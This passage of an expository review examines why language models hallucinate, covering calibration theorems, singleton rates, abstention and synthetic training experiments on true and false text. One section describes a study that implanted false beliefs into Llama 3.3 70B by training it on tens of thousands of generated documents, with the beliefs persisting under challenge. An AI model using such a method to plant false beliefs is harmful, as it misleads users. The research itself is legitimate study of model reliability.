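The slope of this expression at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T), which has magnitude δ, so a small change in s lowers the loss whenever δ isn't zero. Suppose the model writes texts in T 70% of the time and the source produces them 60% of the time. Setting s to about 0.64 brings the model's share down to 60% and reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per text. No such improvement is possible for a model that has reached a minimum of the loss.

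This argument assumes that the network can come close to making the adjustment and that training finds it. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument for confidence calibration needed a similar assumption. The assumption is weaker here because δ involves one threshold and one number, s. Someone with access to the training text could measure δ directly by comparing the share of training texts above the threshold with the share of generated texts above it.

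### Birthdays

Applying the theorem to birthdays requires an estimate of err_iiv. Kalai and colleagues get one by returning to facts without a pattern and adding prompts and abstentions, which Kalai and Vempala had not included. Each prompt asks a question whose correct answer is drawn at random from a set of possible answers, independently of every other question. The training text contains N prompt-response pairs. Each response is either the correct answer or "I don't know", and both count as valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts paired with their correct answer exactly once in the training text, divided by N.

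The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the learning algorithm getting no information about answers missing from its data. Those answers can therefore be treated as if they were drawn after training, when the model's labels are already fixed. So whatever the algorithm, the model is expected to mislabel half of the relevant Is-It-Valid items on unseen questions.

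For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for each person, and with a probability of at least 99% the result is:

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2 is there because each prompt has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The next term allows for bad luck in the sample. The supplement also gives an algorithm with a δ of zero whose error rate is at most sr − sr/365 + 13/√N, again with a probability of at least 99%. If the singleton rate is 0.2 and δ is zero, the two formulas give these limits:

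| Training examples | Error rate of any such model is at least | Error rate of the supplement's algorithm is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no information (the bound is negative) | 0.33 |
| 1 million | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 10 billion | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The lower limit becomes positive only at about 330,000 examples. With web-scale training data, the two limits are nearly equal, and the error rate of the best calibrated model is close to the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues therefore summarise the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in simulations, and Kalai and colleagues say the results largely support it.

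The 20% is an average over all the prompts, including those about famous people. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, and models seldom get it wrong. The errors are mostly about people whose birthday does not appear in the training text. If the source always gives a date, a calibrated model that also always gives one is wrong about such people 364 times out of 365.

The theorem counts facts that appear once in the training text because their number indicates how many other birthdays are missing from it. A model could memorise these facts, and the algorithm in the supplement does so and makes no mistakes about them.

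### Capitals, references and pronouns

Nearly all country capitals appear many times in a large corpus, so their singleton rate (the share that appear exactly once) is about zero, and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them. Consistent with this, Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely hallucinate capitals.

References to books and articles probably have a low singleton rate, because publishing is meant to make work known, and even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its author's website, in a CV and in several indexes. Yet invented references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala mention a court that fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting research that contained made-up cases. These errors don't contradict the theorem, which only gives a minimum error rate, but something else must explain them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a network may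 lack the capacity to store every title alongside everything else it has to encode. If so, looking references up in a database would help, even one built entirely from the training text.

The Is-It-Valid theorem can also account for errors caused by a poor model. If every classifier built from a certain type of model does badly, then every model of that type must make many errors. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model completing "She lost it and was completely out of", where the valid ending is "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He", where it is "his mind". The model uses only the last two words, "out of", which are the same in both prompts, so it can't do better than chance at choosing the valid ending. If the two prompts are equally common, its error rate is at least 1/2. More training text wouldn't help, but a model that could use the first word could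 easily distinguish the two prompts.

### Giving up calibration

Because the bounds subtract δ or miscalibration, they don't rule out a badly calibrated model that makes few errors. But making a model less calibrated doesn't necessarily reduce its errors. Suppose the model from the earlier example puts 99% of its probability on one arbitrary wrong date. Its δ rises to 0.99 and the theorem's minimum error rate falls to 1%, but its actual error rate is over 99.9%.

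Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep Kalai and Vempala's model of the world. They say that a language model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training text, and they call the total probability it gives them its innovation rate. A model that hallucinates must innovate, since everything in the training text is true. They prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated.

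Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of statements that aren't in the training text. If every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, each has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. So a model that gives some probability to even one unseen statement has at least a 1 − K/|U| chance of hallucinating. With 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, this lower bound is 99.9%.

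Das and Srivastava also give bounds on the rate. In the same example, at least 90% of the model's innovation consists of falsehoods, with probability at least 99%. They explain that a model can either spread its probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of which are false, or concentrate it on a few, with no basis for choosing true ones.

Calibration still matters because a calibrated model must give some probability to every true statement, including any missing from the training text, and this forces it to innovate. Das and Srivastava's result therefore divides Kalai and Vempala's argument into two parts: fitting the training text makes a model go beyond that text, and going beyond it leads to falsehoods.

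Under weaker assumptions, one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds has an error term that grows with the number of documents, which left open whether a large enough corpus could eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava answer this question with bounds that don't depend on corpus size for a given innovation rate. More text can still help by reducing the missing mass, and with it the amount of innovation that calibration requires.

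Das and Srivastava also ran an experiment on 2,350 short customer reviews. They trained simple models that predict each word from the previous one to six words, and had one human and four language models judge the generated text. The innovation rate closely tracked the rate of what they counted as hallucination. However, the judges had to decide whether a text could be a review, and a false text can still be a plausible review, so the experiment is better evidence about plausibility than about truth. Das and Srivastava also say it remains unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

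In this framework, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only if it never innovates. A model that only repeated statements from its training text would be little more than a search engine. Das and Srivastava assume in their theorems that the model gets no feedback about which of its new statements are true. They suggest that if someone can check a real system's outputs and retrain it, it may be possible to reduce hallucination without reducing innovation.

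### Validity and breadth

Another group of theorems concerns whether a program can produce new valid text without also covering everything valid. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) study a program that sees a stream of examples from an unknown language and gets no feedback on its mistakes. Results from the 1960s show that such a program can't always identify the language, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can reach a point after which every new string it generates belongs to the language.

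A program that writes only valid texts may do so by leaving out many others that are also valid. Suppose the valid texts are the multiples of some unknown whole number, and the examples so far are 12, 24 and 60. A program that writes only multiples of 12 makes no mistakes, whatever the unknown number is. But if the number is 3, the program leaves out 15, 18 and most other valid texts. A program that writes all the multiples of 3 would include these, but would make mistakes if the number were 12.

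In this simple case, more examples would eventually resolve the conflict. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) study when it is permanent. Kalai and colleagues summarise this work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. This is consistent with the calibration results, since cross-entropy training heavily penalises a model for leaving out anything the source might write. But a model that people use to answer questions can be useful without being able to produce every true sentence.

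### Results from computability theory

Ziwei Xu and colleagues (2024) reach a broader conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, using the theory of what computers can calculate. They count any difference between a model's output and the correct output as a hallucination. Their proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. They list all the models in some computable family and all the questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

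The argument shows that errors exist, but not that users will encounter them. Even infinitely many errors can have a negligible total probability if they occur only on questions that people rarely ask. Suzuki and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that hallucinations can be inevitable in the computability sense and still be statistically negligible, given enough good training data. The singleton theorem is more informative about practice because it gives a rate, but it covers a narrower range of facts.

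Counting every difference from the correct answer as an error also makes "I don't know" a hallucination whenever a correct answer exists. Kalai and colleagues instead treat abstaining as valid, even on questions that no practical computer could answer, such as what a securely encrypted message says. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether hallucination is inevitable comes from these different definitions.

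### How realistic the assumptions are

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text has no errors in order to show that bad data isn't the only cause of hallucination. Real training text does have errors, but this doesn't undermine their conclusion, because a model that fits the text would reproduce those errors in addition to making the ones in the theorems. In the earlier Canberra example, a model that matched its text perfectly would name Sydney 20% of the time.

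The way the theorems define truth is more of a problem. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, a statement is true if the source of the training text could have produced it. Das and Srivastava give the example of a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia. The model hallucinates if and only if it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, so a true statement about someone too obscure for Wikipedia would count as a hallucination, and a false statement from a Wikipedia article would count as a fact. The Is-It-Valid theorem allows any division of texts into valid ones and errors, as long as the source never produces an error, so "valid" can mean actually true.

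The size of the bounds depends most on the assumption that unseen facts follow no pattern. Kalai and Vempala recognise that some people have predictable eating habits, which a model could learn and so hallucinate less about their lunches. Many other facts are partly predictable too. If a model could correctly guess people's nationalities from their names 90% of the time, it would be wrong about 10% of unseen nationalities, compared with over 99% of unseen birthdays. The singleton rate would then greatly overestimate its errors about nationality. Facts can also follow from one another. If Alexa Wilkins had lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday, then she has eaten there at some point, and a model could infer this true statement even though it might appear nowhere in its training text.

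The theorem about birthdays also assumes that users ask the same questions, in the same proportions, as appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect even higher error rates when it doesn't hold. That seems right if users ask about more obscure people than the training questions cover, but the error rate would be lower if they mostly asked about capitals and celebrities.

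Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that some of their simplifications may overstate how likely models are to hallucinate. For example, real documents contain many facts at once, which might make models less likely to hallucinate, and then their bound wouldn't apply. The theorems are most convincing for isolated details that nobody could guess, and they give little indication of how often a model will be wrong about everything else.

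### What abstention changes

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala write that their result doesn't mean hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues restrict the claim to base models. They point out that one could easily build a system that never hallucinates by using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and outputting "I don't know" for everything else. Such a system is a language model in the mathematical sense, but it would predict text very badly.

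The theorem is consistent with this because the system has a large δ. Suppose again that the singleton rate is 0.2, and that the training text always gives a date when someone asks for a birthday. A model that gives the right date for everyone in its training text and abstains for everyone else makes no errors. All of its responses are above the threshold, but only about 80% of the source's are, because the model gives no probability to the dates in the other 20%. Its δ is therefore about 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate and leaves no minimum error rate.

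This model would have an infinite loss, because it gives zero probability to answers that appear in the text. If it spread 1% of its probability for unseen people evenly over the 365 dates, its loss on those people would be 10.5 nats, compared with 5.9 for a model that gave every date the same probability. Averaged over all the examples, abstaining would add about 0.92 nats to the loss per example, so next-token training would push the model back towards guessing. Post-training can use a different objective and doesn't have to preserve the fit to the text, so the theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable for the finished assistant.

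Kalai and colleagues show that adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough to stop a model from inventing facts. Suppose the people who wrote the text answered 70% of birthday questions and abstained on the other 30%. For a person absent from the training data, the best prediction is then "I don't know" 30% of the time and some date the other 70%, so the model would invent fewer dates but still many. The writers abstained when they didn't know the answer, not when it was missing from the model's training data. The two may overlap, since writers are more likely to abstain about obscure people and a model could learn to do the same, but a model that copies how often people abstain won't abstain every time it lacks the answer.

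To abstain at the right times, a model must be able to tell facts it has learned from claims it would be inventing. The theorems don't show whether language models can do this. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's internal activity, from its probabilities or by asking it further questions. They see no conflict between these findings and their own. They argue that even a superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately, because that text includes details missing from its training data, such as people's lunches and birthdays.

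## Training experiments with true and false text

The theorems about hallucination apply to any model that fits its training text, regardless of how it works internally. They don't describe how a network comes to store a fact, or what it learns from text that gives two answers to the same question. Researchers have studied both by writing the training text themselves, so they know which statements are true and how often each appears.

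### How a network learns facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a transformer with 44 million weights on biographies of invented people. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each person had a name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, none of which could be worked out from the others. The biographies stated these attributes in many wordings. The tests for each person used wordings that the model had not seen for that person, so a good score meant that it had stored the fact and not just the sentence.

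The model learned in three phases. It first picked up the overall frequencies, such as how many people came from Shanghai. Its loss then stayed flat at the lowest level a model can reach without information about individuals. It began to connect names with attributes only after this plateau. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people.

During the plateau, the network was developing its attention, the part of a transformer that lets it use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. To predict someone's birthplace, it has to use the name that came earlier. Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. Uneven data shortened the plateau. When some people appeared much more often than others, the model learned to look up facts sooner but then learned about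 the rarer people more slowly. Training on a small group first and then on everyone left the model with more knowledge than a fixed mix did.

As soon as the model started learning about the people in its training text, it also became overconfident about people who weren't in it. During the plateau, its predictions about strangers had matched the overall frequencies, which were the best possible predictions. Afterwards it put too much probability on particular wrong answers. It was still less confident about strangers than about people it had learned about, and Zucchet and colleagues could detect this difference across the population as a whole. That is a weaker ability than telling whether the model has learned or is inventing a single answer.

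The training text did little to reduce this overconfidence because every name in it came from the same fixed group. Web text keeps introducing new names, and overconfidence about them raises the loss, so a base model trained on the web may be less overconfident about unfamiliar names than this one was.

When Zucchet and colleagues then trained the model on a new group of people, it lost much of the information it had stored about the old group within a few hundred steps, and had learned very little about the new one. Including some of the old biographies reduced the forgetting but didn't prevent it. The attention patterns hardly changed, which suggests that the new facts were overwriting the stored ones.

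### Repeating some of the facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem that links hallucination to the singleton rate. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and trained them on film records listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how unevenly the records repeated. The share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%, about half the increase in the singleton rate. This is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also rose.

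They then made some models less calibrated on purpose by counting part of the training data twice. In a training set of 5,000 records, doubling 312 (about 6%) halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect was largest when the singleton rate was high. Doubling every record had no effect because the proportions stayed the same.

The results for transformers were less consistent. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four older models on invented biographies. For T5-Small, a Google model, they used data with a singleton rate of 28% and repeated 5% of the biographies ten times in the last part of training. Hallucination fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though it would have continued to improve slowly without the repetition. For two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination. Repetition at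 the start of training reduced it by 8–10%, and repetition at both stages made little difference.

Hallucination here is measured in text the models generate freely. A model trained many times on some biographies will write about those people more often, and so less often about people it has learned little about. Miao and Kearns give a similar explanation, and warn that such a model might keep bringing up the repeated facts. But writing more often about those people doesn't help a user who asks about someone else. For that user, accuracy on direct questions matters more, and repetition barely changed it.

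### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

Those experiments used only true text. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers from scratch on text that contradicts itself. The main corpus has 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, a correct solution simplifies 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 15.

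In one version of the corpus the errors are random, so the wrong solution might end in 2x + 11 and the solution to the next problem would contain an unrelated error. In the other, the solutions to all problems of the same type follow one false rule. If the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, then 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the answer becomes 2x + 5.

Right and wrong solutions are equally common, so a model with the lowest possible loss would give them equal probability. A real network never reaches that loss, so it might still favour one or the other.

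Researchers usually test for a preference for truth by checking whether the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. Krestnikov shows that this pairwise test is biased when there are many ways to be wrong. If a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and divides the rest equally among ten wrong solutions, it is as likely to be wrong as right. But the correct solution is ten times as likely as any single wrong one, so it wins every comparison.

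Krestnikov's alternative, the aggregate share, adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions]

The model in the example has a share of 50% whether there are two wrong solutions or a thousand. In the main corpus, random errors could take an average of 12 forms per problem. The table gives the results for four model sizes.

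| Weights | Pairwise wins against random errors | Aggregate share against random errors | Aggregate share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest model prefers correct solutions to random errors by only 9 percentage points. Comparing the correct solution with only the one error in the corpus gives a share of 77.6%, which overstates this preference about threefold, and the pairwise test overstates it about fourfold.

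The low shares of the smaller models don't mean that they prefer errors, because small models give some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no errors, the correct answer had a share of 99.7% in the largest model but only 64.1% in the smallest. On another corpus, where a solution is either right or wrong and the problems don't come in contradictory pairs, the preference appeared at 12 million weights and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

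The models do not favor true solutions over false ones when the false ones all follow a single rule. The shares are slightly below 50% mostly because the false solutions are a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the largest model's share is 49.3%. The loss gives reason to expect this result, because if half of the solutions use a(b + c) = ab + c, nothing in the corpus marks that rule as wrong.

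It is less clear why the share rises above 50% for random errors, since this moves the model away from the minimum loss. But giving correct solutions 59% of the probability when they make up half of the text adds only about 0.016 nats per solution to the loss, so training does little to correct the excess.

Random errors also harm a model's written answers less than the false rule does. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, the largest model solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rule. At 12 million weights the figures were 46.7% and 31.7%, even though the aggregate share shows no preference for the truth at that size. When the probability of error is spread over many wrong answers, the correct answer can be the most probable one even with less than half of the total probability.

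### Errors with a pattern

In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that networks are biased towards the truth because it is easier to compress. One correct rule covers every problem, whereas a network has to memorise random errors one by one. If so, making a system of errors more complicated should strengthen the bias towards the truth.

Two experiments seemed to confirm this. In the first, each wrong solution followed a rule drawn at random from several false rules. Going from one false rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, but the aggregate share stayed at 48%. With ten rules, the pairwise score was 90% and the aggregate share was only 39%. In the second, the false rule added a number from a table to the first product in each solution, and the table had between 1 and 64 entries. As the table grew, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% against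 the one wrong answer in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% against all the wrong answers the table allowed.

Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that models favour the truth more strongly when the false system is more complex. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that models prefer the truth at every size and that something other than length makes them score below chance against a consistent false rule.

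With a single entry, the table is one consistent false rule, but the correct answer still had a share of 55.6% in the largest model and more in the smaller ones. Consistency evidently does not always give a false answer an equal share. This result remains unexplained, though it may be because the rule makes only the first multiplication in a solution wrong and leaves the later steps correct.

Whether the model can predict the error seems to matter. In a further experiment, the wrong answer was the correct product plus one of ten fixed numbers, chosen by the last digit of a number in the problem, a pattern the model could learn. At 474 million weights, the correct answer's share was 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the errors were random. When the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49%. The gap between random and learnable errors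 persisted in models of up to 3 billion weights.

The correct answer still had a 65.1% share against the one wrong answer that fits the pattern, so the 43.4% doesn't show that the model preferred the false system. The aggregate share fell below half because of the probability on other wrong answers, which could just mean that the model was less sure of its arithmetic. Krestnikov kept only the ratios between probabilities, which can't distinguish the two explanations.

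Frequency had a much larger effect than any of this. When the consistent false rule outnumbered the truth 60 to 40, a model with 3.5 million weights preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80 to 20 it did so in 90%. The pairwise test is fair here because the rule allows only one wrong solution to each problem. Although both percentages are higher than the false rule's share of the text, the model was following the majority imperfectly. At 60 to 40, a model that matched the text's proportions exactly would give the false solution a probability of 60% on every problem, and so would prefer it in every pair.

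Correct answers did better when the errors were random. With four different wrong solutions for every correct one, a model with no preference would give the correct solution 20% of the probability. The model with 86 million weights gave it 36%, but still gave most of the probability to errors.

Krestnikov found a similar result for consistent errors outside mathematics. Krestnikov changed every name in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, using one fixed list of substitutions such as France to Japan and Paris to Tokyo. Models trained on the mixture scored the true version of a new paragraph higher than the altered version in only 46–49% of pairs.

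### Truthful and untruthful writers

Unlike Krestnikov's corpora, real text often contains signs of whether its author is careful, and a model can use these to predict whether the next statement will be true. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models learn to distinguish truth from falsehood this way, by grouping similar writers into "personas". Accurate writers tend to have features in common, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model that places a writer in this group can then predict that the writer will be accurate on other subjects too.

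To test whether this depends on the training text, they trained small transformers on equations from several invented writers, with the writer's label in front of each equation. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. For instance, if the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, 3 and 2 could give 5 or 1. In the first corpus, writers A and B almost always used the true meanings and C almost always used the false ones. Writer G used the true meanings of three operators and never appeared with the fourth. When completing G's equations with the fourth operator, the model favoured the true answer.

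In the second corpus, A, B and C were each right about only two of the four operators. The corpus again included true answers for every operator, but the model now favoured the false answer for G on the fourth operator, because the writer most similar to G was wrong about it. The model could extend G's accuracy to a new operator only if the corpus contained writers who were accurate about all four.

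Joshi and colleagues also looked for the answers in the first model's hidden states. Probes recovered the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of writer the equation came from. Probes for an unrelated operation did much worse. The model therefore seems to compute both answers and then output the one that fits the writer.

Related effects appeared in Alpaca, a 2023 model trained to follow instructions. The experiments used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Training Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions raised its rate of truthful answers to the rest from 39% to 74%, according to an automated judge. Human evaluators found a smaller rise, from 32% to 58%. Training on false answers reduced the automated score to 10%, and training on ordinary quiz questions didn't improve it.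 A probe could also predict from the question alone, somewhat better than chance, whether Alpaca would answer truthfully.

The questions are about unrelated facts, so Alpaca couldn't have learned the new answers from the old ones. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training moved it towards a truthful persona. But they acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption. "No" is often the right answer, so Alpaca may partly have learned to say "no" more often. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, whereas training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

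### True statements near true ones

In the equation experiment, a label identified the writer. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) removed every clue except the statements themselves. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If so, judging whether one statement is true helps a model predict the next.

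Their training examples contain two statements, each with a subject and an attribute, such as "The capital city of France" and "Paris". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are chosen at random from a list of A possible attributes. Suppose ρ is 0.8, A is large, and the model has memorised all the correct attributes. The table shows its loss in nats on the second attribute, depending on whether it uses the first statement to infer if the example's attributes are correct or random.

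| | Loss on true examples (80%) | Loss on random examples (20%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't infer the kind | 0.22 | 1.61 + ln A | 0.50 + 0.2 ln A |
| Infers the kind | 0 | ln A | 0.2 ln A |

A model that doesn't infer the kind of example does best by giving the correct attribute a probability of about 0.8 and spreading the rest over the list. A model that does can be certain after a true statement and spread its probability evenly after a false one. The difference is 0.50 nats, or 0.72 bits, which is the binary entropy of ρ:

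H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The saving is greatest when ρ is 0.5, at 0.69 nats, and shrinks to 0.06 nats when ρ is 0.99. The maximum is much larger than the 0.03 nats in the earlier example of encyclopedias and forum posts, where careless writers were still right 60% of the time and one statement revealed little about the writer. A random attribute is almost never correct here, so the first statement is almost enough to tell whether the writer is accurate.

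Ravfogel and colleagues analysed how a one-layer transformer can make this inference. For the subject "France", the layer adds a component for the expected attribute, "Paris", and subtracts one for France. For the attribute "Paris", it subtracts the Paris component and adds the France one. These contributions largely cancel when the statement is true, leaving a short vector, but they don't cancel when the statement pairs France with "Rome", so the vector is longer.

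The network then rescales all vectors to the same length, a standard step called normalisation. This enlarges whatever remains in the short vector, including the component for the second statement's correct attribute. The model's next prediction is therefore confident after a true statement and more spread out after a false one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this model, a direction separates true statements from false ones only after the rescaling. The network learns this truth direction without anyone labelling a statement as true.

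They then trained a less restricted version with 512 subjects and ρ set to 0.99. It memorised the attributes within 1,000 batches, and at that stage it predicted the correct attribute even after a false statement. The truth direction appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model began to give the memorised attribute less probability after a false statement. The direction still emerged when only one example in a thousand was false, although it took longer, but it didn't emerge when every example was true. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences about real people and places also memorised first and separated true from false later.

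In these experiments, a "true" attribute is the one that most often accompanies its subject in the training text. The truth direction therefore tracks whether a statement agrees with what the model has memorised. If most of the corpus named Sydney as Australia's capital, such a model would represent "Canberra" as the false answer.

The saving also depends on whether true statements cluster in ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled whether each event happened. The annotators labelled about 2.1% of the events "certainly false". Two events from the same article both had this label about 0.09% of the time, twice as often as they would if the labels were independent. However, the label marks events that the article presents as not having happened, so an accurate report that a merger fell through would count. The result therefore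 shows that denials cluster in news articles, which is weak evidence that false statements do.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran a more direct test on Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta with 8 billion weights. They gave it sentences stating which language someone speaks and measured the probability of the correct last word. This probability was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences of the same kind than after two true ones. The hypothesis predicts such a drop, but false sentences are also surprising, and surprising text might make a model less confident even when it is true. In further support of the hypothesis, adding the difference between the average hidden states for true and false sentences tended to raise the probability of the correct word, even after false sentences.

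### From small models to large ones

Small synthetic experiments can show that a cause is sufficient. Ravfogel and colleagues controlled everything in their training text, so they could show that the clustering of true statements can by itself lead next-token prediction to produce a truth direction. Such experiments can't show how strongly true statements cluster on the web, or whether a large model develops its truth direction the same way.

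The details seem to differ in larger models. Ravfogel and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion weights, from different points in its training. They measured how many facts it could complete and how well a probe could distinguish true preceding statements from false ones. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks true preceding statements above false ones, so guessing would score 0.50.

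| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Memorisation of facts and separation of true from false rose together, with no long gap between them. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because a real model is trained on new facts throughout its training. They also found no sign that normalisation created the separation in Pythia, where the separation built up gradually over many layers.

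Another limitation is that falsehoods in a synthetic corpus contradict little other text. In Krestnikov's corpus, the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c contradicts only the correct solutions. In real text, a false law of gravity would conflict with descriptions of planetary orbits, tides and much of engineering. When Krestnikov added checks that linked the false solutions to other kinds of problem, the smallest model preferred the true solution in 71% of pairs, up from 47%. The largest model preferred it in 61%. These results come only from the pairwise test, so they may overstate the effect.

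In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained consistent falsehoods into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a model that could already answer many factual questions correctly. For each false claim, they used another language model to write 40,000 documents, including textbooks and news articles, set in a world where the claim was true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama to predict the next token in the combined text. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

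Llama then used the false temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Most of the plausible falsehoods survived when Slocum and colleagues told Llama that its training had included something false, or had a second model argue against the claim over several turns. This agrees with Krestnikov's finding that next-token training doesn't filter out consistent errors, and Llama is more than 20 times larger than Krestnikov's largest model. However, most false claims on the web don't have 40,000 documents supporting them in every detail, as these did.

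Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, Llama used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the law as false when asked to find errors in a text. The new documents evidently didn't erase what it had learned in earlier training. Experiments that start from an untrained network can't detect this effect.

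Small models may also make training look more orderly than it is. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests whether models at different stages of pretraining track what is true or only what sounds true. It uses obvious examples in the prompt, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, and then asks about claims where appearances mislead, such as the true but wrong-sounding claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Performance rose and fell during training instead of improving steadily, so a model that can separate true from false at one stage may do it less well later.

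## How well base models' predictions match facts

Researchers know exactly how often each fact appears in a synthetic corpus, but in real text they have to count, which is difficult because writers can state the same fact in many ways. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted documents that mention two names together, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet Dante was born.

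"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" compares models' answers to quiz questions with the number of documents in several training corpora that mention both the main name in the question and the name that answers it. The models saw four example questions with answers, but no text in which to look anything up. On a question set called TriviaQA, BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 training documents mentioned both names, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

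A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. They found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. Having both names in the same document still matters for accuracy, because among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning just one of the names did not predict accuracy.

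Human annotators who had the relevant Wikipedia text did best on questions about rare facts, and so did language models that received the right passage. So these questions aren't harder to understand, though their answers might still be harder to guess.

To test whether matching documents improve a model's answers, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a web corpus, then trained a second one after deleting every matching document for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many matching documents, and both models did badly on questions that had few. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, and the reduced training made the second model slightly worse overall, which probably accounts for a small part of the drop.

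Later studies of models with public training text found similar results. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examines six saved copies of the open model OLMo from different points in its training. The logarithm of a fact's frequency strongly predicted whether OLMo could recall it, and this relationship appeared early in training. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how often a person or thing appears from how often a particular name for it appears, since Mark Twain, for example, is also called Samuel Clemens. In Pythia-12B, accuracy rose with both frequencies. For standard names, the frequency of the person or thing was the better predictor, which suggests that models can combine some of what they learn under different names.

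### Recalling references

If models invent references because they lack the capacity to store them all, as Kalai and Vempala suggested, larger models should invent fewer.

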